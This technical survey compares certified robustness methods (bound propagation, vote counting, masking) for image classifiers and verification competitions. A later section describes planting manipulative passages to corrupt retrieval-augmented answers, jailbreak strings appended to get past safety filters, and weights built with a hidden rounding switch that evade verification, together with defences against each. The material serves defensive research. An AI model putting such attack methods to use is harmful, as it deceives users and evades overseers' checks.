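Network size does not explain the gap on CIFAR-10. The IBP network has 17 million weights, while Metzen and Yatsura report 11 million for the base classifier in column voting. The base classifier is a ResNet-18, which is a better design for photographs, but ablation lets the defender use any design without changing the proof.

More training compute would probably have helped IBP, but not enough to match column voting. On the three small networks, training on all positions raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 1 to 6 points over training on ten random ones. Adding 6 points to the large network's 30.3% would still leave it about 21 points behind column voting.

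The reported training times understate the compute IBP used on MNIST. Chiang and colleagues ran all-patch training on four GPUs, and the three MNIST networks took 7.2, 28.4 and 65.2 GPU hours. The average is 33.6, four times the 8.4 hours that Levine and Feizi quote, so their figure seems to be clock time on four GPUs. But the fully connected network, which gave the best result, also needed the least compute, at 7.2 GPU hours.

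Levine and Feizi certified column voting with the global rule. Checking each patch position separately could have improved its MNIST result somewhat, but even a gain of 3 points, as Metzen and Yatsura typically saw, would leave it about 5 points behind IBP.

The square patch favours column voting, because a short, wide patch reaches many more bands. Metzen and Yatsura report that patches 24 pixels wide and 1 high, or 12 wide and 2 high, reduce the certified accuracy of column voting on CIFAR-10 almost to zero. Structural methods that don't use columns also have an advantage on CIFAR-10. Voting on 12×12 blocks certified 55.7% of validation images against 5×5 patches. BagCert, which uses a network with small receptive fields, certified at least 40% against every 24-pixel rectangle tested. The IBP network certified 25.1% against its worst rectangle, which had slightly more pixels.

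### A few altered pixels

Chiang and colleagues tested sparse attacks on 1, 4 and 10 pixels and report these certified accuracies, with clean accuracy in brackets.

| Pixels changed | MNIST, IBP | MNIST, random ablation | CIFAR-10, IBP | CIFAR-10, random ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.0% (98.4%) | 90.3% (96.7%) | 40.0% (48.4%) | 68.6% (78.3%) |
| 4 | 90.8% (97.8%) | 79.1% (96.7%) | 31.2% (42.2%) | 61.3% (78.3%) |
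| 10 | 86.8% (95.2%) | 29.2% (96.7%) | 25.6% (37.0%) | 45.0% (78.3%) |

Random ablation does badly on MNIST with 10 altered pixels because the leading class needs 95% of the votes, and few digits reach that when each copy shows only 45 scattered pixels out of 784, as in the model compared here. A copy has a 6% chance of containing at least one altered pixel if the attacker changes one pixel, 21% for four and 45% for ten. The leading class needs half the votes plus this probability, or 56%, 71% and 95% respectively.

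The comparison was unequal. The clean accuracies suggest that each attack size had its own IBP network, while a single ablation model, the one with the largest median certificate, was tested against all three. An ablation model that keeps fewer pixels would need a smaller vote share to certify a digit against ten altered pixels, and might have certified more digits.

On CIFAR-10, the order reverses for the same reason as with patches. IBP's clean accuracy is between 37% and 48%, and its certified accuracy can't exceed that. Ablation certified 45.0% of images against 10 altered pixels, more than the IBP network classified correctly without an attack.

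The networks also differed in size, as Chiang and colleagues point out. For sparse attacks, IBP used the fully connected network, with about 0.8 million weights on CIFAR-10, while random ablation used a ResNet-18. But a convolutional network, the usual choice for photographs, made the IBP results worse, because the sparse bound is looser when each neuron sees only a small window. Against 10 altered pixels on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy fell from 25.6% with the fully connected network to 13.8% with a convolutional one, even with first-layer filters widened to 11×11. On MNIST with 4 altered pixels, it fell from 90.8% to 75.9% with 3×3 filters.

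A fully connected network of this size classifies CIFAR-10 poorly even with much looser training. When the researchers trained one on a single random 2×2 patch per step, so loosely that only 3.2% of images got a certificate, its clean accuracy was 52.8%. Ablation certified more than 52.8% of images against 4 altered pixels. The IBP network in this comparison was therefore limited by its design as well as its training.

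The attacks on CIFAR-10 may also have differed. The sparse rule in Chiang and colleagues' paper adds up a neuron's k largest weights, and a colour image has three weights per pixel. If they applied the rule as written, k counts colour values, whereas random ablation lets the attacker change all three values of each chosen pixel. IBP would then have been certified against a weaker attack, and the true gap on CIFAR-10 would be wider than the table shows. MNIST is unaffected because its images are grey.

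### No repeat with newer training methods

Nobody appears to have repeated the patch comparison with the certified-training methods of 2022 to 2026, such as SABR and MTL-IBP, which target ℓ∞ attacks, so its IBP results still come from networks trained in 2020 or earlier. In 2021, Metzen and Yatsura reported 86% clean and 60% certified accuracy for BagCert on CIFAR-10 with 5×5 patches, and they compared it with the same IBP result of 47.8% clean and 30.3% certified accuracy. In their 2023 survey, Xiang and colleagues list no later patch defence that uses bound propagation, and they describe the IBP defence as extremely compute-intensive to train.

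Newer work on bound propagation for these attacks has focused on verification. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks*, tighten the sparse rule by using each pixel's actual value. Suppose a neuron has weights 3, −4 and 1 and inputs 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, and the attacker may change one input. The older rule allows the neuron's value to move by 4 in either direction. But inputs must stay between 0 and 1, so the first can rise by only 0.1 and the second can move by only 0.5 either way. The neuron's value can therefore rise by at most 2 and fall by at most 2.7. The new rule also handles colour images by treating a pixel's three channels together. It made CoVerD, a complete verifier for sparse attacks, between 1.24 and 7.07 times faster on its hardest benchmarks. A tighter rule could also help training, but the paper uses it for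 verification.

In *Robustness Verification against Adversarial Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation*, Nakagawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026) avoid checking each patch position separately. They divide the image into non-overlapping groups of pixels and let the attacker change up to k groups, each by a Euclidean distance of at most ε. Their relaxation replaces the choice of groups with a single limit of kε on the sum of these distances over all groups. The relaxed set contains every attack in the original set, so a proof for the relaxed set also holds for the original. They report verifying 91% of samples on an adversarially trained network, compared with at most 70% for earlier methods. These figures aren't comparable with the 2020 results, because the 2020 patches may take any pixel values and sit at any position, including across group borders.

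A fair repeat of the comparison would need newer training methods for IBP and newer structural defences. Newer training might recover some of the clean accuracy that IBP loses, which accounts for most of its deficit on CIFAR-10. However, certified accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks of size 8/255 has risen by only 3.5 points since 2018, and the gap on patches is now about 30 points. Progress on ℓ∞ attacks may be a poor guide to progress on patches, since a patch changes only a few pixels but changes them completely.

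Checking the finished networks would also be slow. The newer training methods rely on branch and bound, and a 5×5 patch has 784 possible positions on a CIFAR-10 image. At one second per position, a single machine would need about 91 days to check the 10,000 test images.

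## Why structural certificates reach large models

As a network grows, a certificate's proof can take more computation, its bounds can get looser, and the defender may have to sacrifice more accuracy to obtain it. Bound propagation has the first two problems and vote counting almost entirely avoids them, which explains most of the difference in the size of network that each approach can handle.

Vote counting takes a fixed number of forward passes, which are ordinary runs of the network. Column voting on CIFAR-10 takes 32 passes whether the base classifier has 11 million weights or 11 billion, though each pass is slower in a larger network. The slack in the proof doesn't change either, because the proof assumes that the attacker controls all 8 bands that a 5×5 patch touches, out of 32, whatever the network's depth.

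The arithmetic needed for linear bounds grows quickly with network size. In a fully connected network with L layers of n neurons each, one forward pass takes about Ln² multiplications, and interval bound propagation (IBP) takes about twice as many. CROWN runs a backward calculation for every hidden neuron. For each layer, it carries an n×n matrix of coefficients, with one row per neuron, back through every earlier layer. Each step multiplies two n×n matrices, which takes n³ multiplications. The total for the whole network is about L²n³/2, the same as Ln/2 forward passes.

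| Method and network | Work, in forward passes |
|---|---|
| Column voting on CIFAR-10, any network | 32 |
| IBP, any network | about 2 |
| CROWN, 6 layers of 256 neurons | about 770 |
| CROWN, 6 layers of 4,096 neurons | about 12,000 |
| CROWN, 24 layers of 4,096 neurons | about 49,000 |

Verifiers save some of this work by skipping neurons that a quick interval pass has shown to be stable. α-CROWN adds work because it repeats the backward calculation at every step of its search for better slopes.

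### How looseness builds up with depth

IBP needs little enough compute to run on any network, but its bounds get looser with depth. For example, suppose a layer maps x₁ and x₂ to x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. Applying it twice gives 2x₁ and 2x₂, so inputs between −1 and 1 give outputs between −2 and 2. IBP's bounds are −2 to 2 after the first application, which is exact, but −4 to 4 after the second. Each further pair of layers doubles the ratio of the IBP interval's width to the true width, so the interval is 32 times too wide after ten layers.

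In that example, each layer loosens the bounds by a factor of about 1.4. If the factor were 1.5, the bounds would be 58 times too wide after ten layers and about 640 million times after fifty. For small attacks, the width of the bounds is roughly proportional to ε, so a verifier whose bounds are 58 times too wide can certify only changes about 58 times smaller than those the network withstands.

Linear bounds are exact in this example at any depth because it contains no ReLUs. In a real network they still depend on a tight range for every hidden neuron, and a test by Vorobyov and Ilyushin suggests how much. To save memory, they split each network's weight matrices between two GPUs. Computing linear bounds for the hidden neurons would have required constant communication between the GPUs, so in some layers they used intervals for those neurons and kept linear bounds for the outputs. They compared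 the results with ordinary CROWN on three MNIST networks from an earlier verification competition, each with 256 neurons per layer, at ε = 0.02.

| Layers | Largest drop in a lower bound | Largest rise in an upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0 | about 0 |
| 4 | 5.64 | 3.98 |
| 6 | 792 | 750 |

The bounds stayed sound, but a network would need a margin of several hundred points to be certified with the bounds in the last row. The error grew 140-fold between four and six layers. The test covered only one width and three depths, so the exact rate may not hold for other networks, but the growth fits the theory that Vorobyov and Ilyushin cite, in which interval widths grow exponentially with depth.

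Certified training can reduce the factor lost at each layer by changing the weights, but this lowers the network's accuracy. Even with this training, the networks that Kaulen trained for the 2026 competition have only seven layers, and α,β-CROWN still needs branch and bound to certify many of their answers.

### A limit that better slopes can't remove

Linear methods have a limit of their own. The earlier example that took two splits to settle had the margin 2.5 − z₁ − z₂, where z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The network is safe, but CROWN alone can't certify it. Its upper lines for the two neurons are

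z₁ ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 and z₂ ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1.

Adding them gives z₁ + z₂ ≤ x₁ + 2, which allows the sum to reach 3 and the margin to fall to −0.5. The first line touches the ReLU's graph only where x₁ + x₂ is −2 or 2, and the second only where x₁ − x₂ is −2 or 2. No input meets both conditions, so z₁ and z₂ can't both reach their upper bounds at once, but a method that encloses each neuron separately cannot use that fact.

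Salman, Yang and colleagues studied this limit in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019). They showed that many existing verifiers were versions of the same calculation, which replaces each neuron's graph with a convex region, and that none of them could do better than the tightest such region allows. They then solved that best case exactly for a range of MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, which took more than 22 CPU-years. The exact solution closed little of the gap between what verifiers could prove and what attacks could break, so better slopes alone would not have been enough to close it.

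One way past the barrier is to bound several neurons together. In the example, a joint bound on the two neurons is

z₁ + z₂ ≤ x₁ + 1,

which lowers the earlier limit by 1 and gives a margin of at least 1.5 − x₁, or 0.5 at worst. This is the true minimum. The difficulty is choosing which neurons to combine, because 1,000 unstable neurons form about 500,000 pairs and 166 million triples.

Cutting planes also add constraints that link neurons, and a verifier can learn them during branch and bound. If the search shows that no counterexample exists with two particular neurons both on, the verifier can add that as a constraint in every later case.

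Branch and bound also gets past the barrier, because a neuron split into its on and off states no longer needs a relaxation. However, the number of cases can double with every split. Zhou and colleagues explain in *Clip-and-Verify* why the bounds in each case are also looser than they need to be. Hidden neurons usually outnumber outputs by several orders of magnitude, so existing verifiers compute the hidden neurons' ranges once, at the start, and reuse them in every case. Each split shrinks the set of inputs in a case, but the hidden ranges stay as wide as before.

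Their remedy is to tighten a hidden neuron's range using only the constraints that the splits have added. Suppose a neuron computes 2x₁ + x₂, with both inputs between −1 and 1, so its lower bound is −3. The current case requires x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0. Starting from the lowest point, where both inputs are −1, the sum has to rise by 2. Each unit increase in x₁ adds 2 to the neuron's value, while each unit increase in x₂ adds only 1, so the method raises x₂ from −1 to 1. The new lower bound is therefore −1. With many inputs, the method sorts them by how much they increase the neuron's value per unit of progress toward meeting the constraint, and changes those with the smallest increase first.

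A graphics processor can do this for many neurons and cases at once. In a comparison by Zhou and colleagues, one round took 0.0028 seconds, while Gurobi, a commercial solver for linear programs, took 2.47 seconds to compute bounds of about the same accuracy, even when limited to ten iterations. Speed matters because the verifier repeats the calculation throughout the search.

### Where the memory goes

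Large networks can also exhaust a graphics processor's memory. The weights of a layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 neurons take up about 4 GB. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin ran CROWN on a network with one such layer, in batches of 2,048 inputs, memory use peaked at 26.8 GB. Splitting the weights and the coefficient tables between two processors cut the peak to 13.5 GB on each.

The coefficient tables can be much larger than the weights. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has 100,352 neurons, and the network's input has 150,528 pixel values, so a table with one coefficient for each pair would have 15 billion entries and fill 60 GB. The largest graphics processor that competitors could choose in the 2026 verification competition had 24 GB of memory. A verifier can process such a table in slices, which needs less memory but takes longer.

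Once branch and bound begins, most of the memory goes to the slopes. α-CROWN keeps a separate slope for each unstable neuron and each quantity it bounds, and branch and bound needs a new set for every case. For the six-layer MNIST network, the weights take 1.5 MB and the slopes about 1.5 GB. Peak memory was 212 MB when the verifier handled 512 cases at a time and 1,537 MB when it handled 4,096.

Convolutional networks and transformers showed the same pattern. A residual network for CIFAR-100 had 95 MB of weights and more than 4 GB of slopes, even though α-CROWN proved the property without any splits. A small transformer with 0.3 MB of weights needed about 1 GB for 78 cases. Dividing the weights between two processors had cut peak memory by 34–39% when CROWN ran alone on wide networks. In these searches it saved no memory, and the extra communication raised the peak slightly. Vorobyov and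 Ilyushin conclude that the next step should be to divide the slopes between processors. Until then, a verifier can save memory by handling fewer cases at a time, but the search takes longer.

### Network sizes in the 2026 competition

The networks in the 2026 competition range from a few hundred parameters to 138 million. Ladner and colleagues report these results, among others, for the winner, α,β-CROWN.

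| Problem set | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Residual network, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
| Image generators | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
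| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify, because a very large network can have only a few inputs for an attacker to vary. The image generators take a distance and four random numbers as input, so a verifier can divide the input range into small pieces. The lattice networks have two inputs.

VGG-16 has far more inputs, but in some of its verification problems only one pixel changes. The first layer uses 3×3 filters, so one pixel can reach 9 positions with 64 neurons at each, or 576 of the layer's 3.2 million neurons. In the second layer it can reach 1,600. Every other neuron in these layers has a fixed value, so the verifier doesn't need to relax it. The pixel's influence spreads in later layers, but if the change is small, most neurons there stay clearly on or off. VGG-16 is also less complex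 for a verifier than its parameter count suggests, because about 124 million of its parameters are in the three fully connected layers at the end, which contain fewer than 10,000 neurons.

This explanation doesn't cover the problems in which every pixel may change. Those are feasible only if each change is small, and the benchmark description doesn't give the size. The problems were also not especially hard. Two other verifiers each proved 15 of the 18, and no verifier found a counterexample to any. The time limits averaged 20 minutes per problem, compared with 100 seconds for the vision transformers. The results therefore show that α,β-CROWN can run on a network of this size, but not that VGG-16 is robust to attacks of the size researchers usually test.

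The proposers made the vision transformer problems harder by removing every picture for which an attack succeeded or a basic version of CROWN already gave a proof. They had also simplified the networks, which have two or three layers and classify only about 60% of unattacked pictures correctly. A different verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 problems. This result is hard to check because the proposers had removed nearly all the false claims that could expose a faulty verifier.

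### Why transformers are harder to bound

Transformers, the design behind current language models, add a difficulty that ReLU networks don't have. Each layer compares every word with every other by multiplying pairs of numbers that both depend on the input. Linear bounds are exact when a linear layer multiplies an uncertain number by a fixed weight, but the product of two uncertain numbers needs a relaxation. For a sentence of 20 words with 768 numbers per word, each layer requires about 307,000 such products to compare the words and as many again to combine the results.

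The standard method encloses each product between two planes. Suppose q and k both lie between −1 and 1. A valid upper bound on their product is

qk ≤ q − k + 1.

This is exact at q = −1, k = 1, but at q = 1, k = −1 it gives 3, although the product is −1. A second plane, k − q + 1, is exact at the second point and gives 3 at the first. The smaller of the two is a much better bound, but it is not a plane, and if a verifier carried both planes through every product, the number of combinations would grow exponentially.

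Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, write the smaller plane with a ReLU, as

q − k + 1 − ReLU(2(q − k)).

The verifier can then replace this ReLU by a line with slope α, as CROWN does for ordinary neurons. The result is 1 + (1 − 2α)(q − k), which is the first plane when α = 0, the second when α = 1, and the constant 1 when α = ½. The constant is never more than 2 too high, while either plane can be 4 too high. One version of their method picks a plane based on the ranges of the inputs, and another uses gradient steps to search for the best slopes. On 1,400 problems from ten sentiment classifiers, including TinyBERT, a small language model, their method gave tighter results than the earlier one on most problems but took more computing time.

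*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests a larger model, GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters and 12 layers. It reports that changes of size 0.002 to the model's internal representation of the text can't change the next word it predicts for 40% of samples. The calculation includes a safety factor of 2, which the paper checks against random samples and attacks but doesn't derive. With a factor of 1.5 the rate was 54%, though some of those certificates were apparently false. The factor of 2 produced no false certificates in 450 tests on GPT-2 and a much smaller model, but such tests can't rule them out, so the results are not certificates in the strict sense.

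### Patches on ImageNet

Vote counting can use networks like these without bounding anything inside them, but the base classifier has to recognise a picture from a small part of it. This was initially a serious limitation on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. In 2020 Levine and Feizi reached a clean accuracy of 44.6% but certified only 13.9% of pictures against 42×42 patches, less than a third of those classified correctly.

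The counting rule doesn't get worse with larger images. A square patch covering 2% of an image is about 14% as wide as the image at any resolution, so if the bands widen in proportion, the patch reaches the same share of them. With bands 19 pixels wide on a 224-pixel image, a 32×32 patch reaches 50 of the 224 bands. If all the other votes go to a single rival, the true class needs at least 163 votes. Certification therefore improves as networks classify more bands correctly, without any change to the proof.

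Vision transformers suit this task because they cut a picture into small tiles, typically 16×16 pixels, and can process any subset of them, whereas a convolutional network has to process the hidden area as well. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers*, by Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), skips the hidden tiles. A 19-pixel band touches 28 or 42 of the 196 tiles, so classifying all 224 bands takes about as much work as 34 full passes. The defender can reduce the work further by starting a band only every 8 pixels, though the patch then reaches 7 of the 28 bands, or 25% instead of 22%.

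The second reason is accuracy. *Towards Practical Certifiable Patch Defense with Vision Transformer*, by Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), reports 78.6% clean accuracy on ImageNet and 41.7% certified accuracy against patches covering 2% of the image.

Masking methods reach higher figures because the network receives nearly the whole picture. PatchCleanser needs a set of masks such that at least one covers the patch wherever it is. If the masks start every s pixels, a patch p pixels wide may begin up to s − 1 pixels after the start of the last mask that begins at or before it, so the masks must be p + s − 1 pixels wide. A certificate requires the network to give the right answer under every pair of masks and under each mask alone. The table gives the computation this requires for a 32×32 patch on a 224×224 picture.

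| Masks per side | Mask width | Picture hidden by one mask | Passes for a certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 96 pixels | 18% | 45 |
| 6 | 64 pixels | 8% | 666 |
| 12 | 48 pixels | 5% | 10,440 |

Using more masks lets each one hide less of the picture but requires more passes through the network. With six masks per side, the 2022 PatchCleanser paper reports 62.1% certified accuracy on ImageNet against patches covering 2% of the picture, and 83.9% clean accuracy, which is close to that of the same network without a defence. A graphics processor running 1,000 passes per second would need about 0.7 seconds to certify one picture and 9 hours for the 50,000 pictures in the validation set. Answering an ordinary query takes less computation than certifying it, since 36 passes are enough when the predictions under all the first masks agree.

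| Method | What the network sees | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Share of correct answers certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column voting, 2020 | One band | 44.6% | 13.9% | 31% |
| Voting with a vision transformer, 2022 | One band | 78.6% | 41.7% | 53% |
| PatchCleanser, 2022 | All but one or two masks | 83.9% | 62.1% | 74% |

Part of the improvement may come from differences in relative patch size, because a 42-pixel square covers 2% of an image 299 pixels wide but 3.5% of one 224 pixels wide. Still, certified accuracy more than quadrupled in two years, and the proofs stayed as simple as before.

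Some later work on ImageNet offers other guarantees. For example, CostCert covers a model's top few predicted labels, and MRCert covers images that may already contain a patch.

### Votes over documents and prompts

The same argument works for language models if the system can divide its input into parts and answer from each part separately. A natural example is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches a collection of documents and gives the passages it finds to a language model along with the user's question. An attacker who plants one false or manipulative passage in the collection can change the answer, because the model normally reads all the passages together.

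*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents RobustRAG, a defence that asks the model the question once for each passage and then combines the answers. A planted passage can affect only the answer that came from it. One version extracts keywords from each answer, keeps those that appear in enough answers, and asks the model to write a final answer using only the question and those keywords.

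Suppose the system retrieves ten passages, the attacker controls one, and a keyword must appear in at least three answers to be kept. On the clean passages, "Paris" appears in seven answers, "capital" in five and "Lyon" in one. Replacing one passage changes each count by at most 1, so "Paris" stays at six or more and "capital" at four or more, while "Lyon" reaches at most two and any new word at most one. The model therefore gets the same keywords whatever the attacker writes, and a deterministic model returns the same answer. A word with a clean count of two or three could fall on either side of the threshold. Certification then requires checking the final answer for every combination of such words, so six of them could require up to 64 extra runs.

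Another version averages the model's next-word probabilities across the ten separate passages, so changing one passage can shift any word's average by at most 0.1 and the top word's lead over the next by at most 0.2. If the lead is more than 0.2, changing one passage therefore can't change the top word. When the lead is small, the system uses the model's prediction without any retrieved text, which the attacker can't influence.

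These proofs need no access to the weights, so they also apply to models that users can reach only through a company's interface. Running a model separately on each of ten passages processes about as much text as one run on all ten, apart from the repeated question. Accuracy falls on questions that need facts from several passages. For example, if one passage names a film's director and another gives the director's birthplace, neither passage alone shows where the film's director was born. The proofs also require that the attacker control only a few of the passages, which may not hold if one person can plant many documents on the same subject.

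*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, by Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), applies the masking idea to harmful requests. Attackers can sometimes get past a safety filter by adding a string of odd characters to a request. The defence, called erase-and-check, deletes parts of the prompt and runs the filter on the full prompt and every shortened copy. If the filter flags any of them as harmful, the system refuses. One of the copies is the original request without the added string, so if the filter catches the original, the attack fails.

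The number of filter runs depends heavily on where the attacker may add text, measured in tokens, the word fragments that language models process. For a 100-token prompt, it comes to:

| What the attacker may add | Filter runs |
|---|---|
| Up to 20 tokens at the end | 21 |
| One block of up to 20 tokens anywhere | 1,811 |
| Up to 3 tokens scattered anywhere | 166,751 |

Each extra copy also raises the chance that the filter flags a harmless request. If the filter wrongly flagged 1% of copies and its errors were independent, using 21 copies would raise the share of harmless requests refused to 19%. The errors on similar copies are probably not independent, so the true increase should be smaller. But unlike the bounds on GPT-2, the guarantee and the number of runs don't depend on the size of the model that reads the text.

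## What each proof assumes and how the assumption fails

A vote-counting certificate holds for a network of any size, but it covers only the complete voting system. Levine and Feizi's column theorem certifies the winner of the vote over all the bands. It makes no assumption about the base classifier, so it doesn't guarantee that network's own answers. A company that wanted faster answers might run the base classifier once on the whole picture instead of 32 times on separate bands. The patch could then influence the only prediction, and no certificate would apply, even if the company had certified many test pictures with the full system.

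Smaller changes to the system can also invalidate certificates. Some of Levine and Feizi's certificates hold only because ties go to the class that comes first in label order, so the attacker may win if the deployed program breaks ties at random. Changing the score that a class needs to get a band's vote changes the votes, so the defender has to certify again. The simplest safeguard is to deploy the same program used for certification, which takes 32 runs per answer.

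### Setting the attacker's limit

A structural certificate also depends on the defender's limit on the size and number of patches. In PatchGuard, Xiang and colleagues assume that the attacker controls one connected region and that the defender knows an upper limit on its size. They focus on a single patch because no defence at the time performed well even in that case.

For one patch of width m and bands of width s, the column rule requires a margin above 2(m + s − 1). Two patches far apart reach twice as many bands, so the margin must exceed 4(m + s − 1). For 5×5 patches and bands 4 pixels wide, this raises the threshold from 16 to 32.

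| Attack | Bands reached | Margin needed |
|---|---|---|
| One patch | 8 | 16 |
| Two patches, one above the other | 8 | 16 |
| Two patches side by side | 13 | 26 |
| Two patches at least 3 columns apart | 16 | 32 |

The defender doesn't know where the patches will be and so has to assume the last row, which leaves almost no room on CIFAR-10, where there are only 32 votes. Larger images leave a little more. With 19-pixel bands on a 224-pixel image, if all the other votes go to a single rival, the winning class needs 163 of the 224 votes to be certified against one 32-pixel patch and 213 against two.

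The defender can apply the rule to the same votes for several attacks, which makes the limit less rigid. For example, a vote of 25 to 5 certifies against one patch up to 6 pixels wide or against two patches each 1 pixel wide.

A realistic limit is harder to choose because certificates limit patch size in pixels, while a sticker has a fixed size in centimetres. If a car halves its distance to a sign, a sticker that was 32 pixels wide becomes 64 pixels wide. It then reaches 82 bands instead of 50, and the required margin rises from 100 to 164. The limit therefore has to be set for the shortest distance at which the system must still be reliable.

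### Votes that depend on more than their region

The count of 8 affected bands is correct only if the other 24 votes don't depend on the patch. Any step that mixes information from across the picture can break this condition.

Many image programs subtract a picture's average brightness before classifying it. If they do this before hiding pixels, turning a 5×5 patch from black to white raises the average of a 32×32 picture by 25/1,024 of the full range, or about 6 brightness levels out of 255. Every pixel in every band then gets about 6 levels darker, so the attack reaches all 32 bands and no margin is wide enough. Filling the hidden area with the picture's average colour would cause a similar leak. Subtracting a constant computed from the training set avoids the first problem, and using a fixed fill value, as Levine and Feizi do, avoids the second. A camera can also cause a leak before the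 software receives the picture, if its automatic exposure darkens the whole frame when a bright sticker appears.

Attention, the transformer step that compares every part of the input with every other part, doesn't invalidate the count when the network receives only one band, but it does when the network processes the whole picture once and each tile produces a vote, because every vote then depends on every tile. Some networks also rescale their features using averages over all the copies they process together, so a copy that contains the patch can change the votes of copies that don't.

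Resizing causes a smaller leak. Suppose the system enlarges a 32-pixel picture to 224 pixels, then cuts it into bands 19 pixels wide. Scaling alone would make a 5-pixel patch 35 pixels wide, but bilinear interpolation, a common way to enlarge pictures, blends neighbouring pixels and spreads the patch over 41 columns. The patch therefore affects 41 + 19 − 1 = 59 bands, and the margin needed is 118. A defender who overlooks the blending might count only 35 + 19 − 1 = 53 bands and use a margin of 106. Cutting the bands before enlarging them avoids the problem.

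Mixing has a large effect in ordinary networks. Xiang and colleagues' patch attack on ResNet-50 raised the share of wrong local predictions from 15.3% to 56.4% on ImageNette and from 27.0% to 67.0% on CIFAR-10.

A defender can test for leaks by changing one region and confirming that every other vote stays identical:

1. Run the system on a picture and save the scores that the base classifier gives each band.
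2. Fill a 5×5 square with random colours and run the system again.
3. Compare the scores of the 24 bands that don't touch the square. All of them should be exactly the same.
4. Repeat with other pictures, positions and fillings, including all black and all white.

Comparing scores is important because a weak leak can change them without changing any votes. Xiang and colleagues note that a feature depends exponentially more on the centre of its receptive field than on the edges, so a leak near the edge could be too small to flip a vote in a few random trials, but a stronger attack might still exploit it. They define the receptive field as the pixels for which the feature's gradient is not zero. This suggests a second test, because a nonzero gradient outside the band reveals a leak. A zero gradient on one picture does not rule out a leak, because a ReLU that is switched off passes no gradient.

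The proof that nothing leaks has to come from the design, because a program can pass these tests and still leak. If the program hides the pixels first and then processes each copy separately, the hidden pixels can't influence the vote.

The test can also fail when there is no leak. Because computers round their results, the order in which a graphics processor adds numbers can change the last digits. Two runs on identical pixels may then give slightly different scores, which may fall on opposite sides of the voting threshold if they are very close to it. A defender who expects at most one such flip can count 9 affected bands instead of 8, which raises the required margin by two.

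### Exact arithmetic and rounded arithmetic

Rounding is a bigger problem for bound propagation because the proof itself is a long calculation. The rules for interval and linear bounds are valid for real numbers, but most programs store numbers with about seven significant digits. In that format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000, so (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 equals 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 equals 1.

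*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) points out that both the verifier and the network make rounding errors, which can invalidate a certificate. It considers an attacker who can choose any input to a fixed network, and a stronger one who also supplies the network's weights. The paper suggests accounting for rounding in both the verifier and the deployed network, or using quantized networks, whose low-precision numbers avoid the problem.

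A more accurate verifier would not be enough, according to *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), because the verifier checks an idealised network. The deployed network computes a different function, and its results can vary with the hardware and the order of operations. An attacker who supplies the weights could exploit the difference, for example by using a sum like the one above as a hidden switch that makes the network behave normally in the verifier's calculation and differently once deployed. Verifying in full precision doesn't reveal the switch unless the deployed network also runs in full precision.

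The verified network may also differ from the deployed one. Verifiers usually work on a copy exported to a standard format, and a company may then compress the weights to make the network faster. The certificate for the exported copy does not cover the compressed network.

These gaps are probably manageable for a network from a trusted source. If the verifier proves a margin of at least 0.5, errors of 0.0001 in the scores can't change the answer, so the defender can require every proven margin to exceed a small buffer. This doesn't protect against weights that an attacker designed to magnify rounding errors. Some verifiers also account for their own rounding. PyRAT came third in the 2026 verification competition, and its developers describe it as sound under floating-point arithmetic when it runs on an ordinary processor.

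### Checking the verifiers

Bound propagation also depends on the verifier having no bugs. The 2026 competition tightened its checks on counterexamples, which must now lie exactly within the allowed input range. Ladner and colleagues explain that the organisers run the network on each submitted input in one fixed software setup and ignore the verifier's reported output.

Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that their reference run also uses rounded numbers, so a counterexample extremely close to the boundary could be valid in one setup and invalid in another.

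The penalty for a wrong answer stayed at 150 points, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). On a benchmark of 1,080 text-classification problems, a verifier called NeuralSAT solved 963 but received 86 penalties, so it finished with −3,270 points and a score of zero. A penalty doesn't necessarily mean a false proof, because invalid counterexamples are also penalized. Another program, Agate, received 955 penalties, and its developer reports that a late bug produced invalid counterexamples.

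False proofs are hard to detect when nobody knows the right answer. *SoundnessBench* (2024) trains networks to give wrong answers at a few chosen points and robustly correct ones almost everywhere else. Standard attacks rarely find these points, so a verifier has to rely on its proof method, and any proof it claims is false. The original set has 26 networks with 206 hidden counterexamples.

The 2026 competition included 60 problems of this type on two networks. The researchers who develop α,β-CROWN proposed the benchmark.

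| Verifier | Proofs | Counterexamples found | Penalties | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 | 530 |
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 | 440 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 | 210 |
| n2v | 0 | 14 | 0 | 140 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 | 140 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 | 110 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 | −930 |

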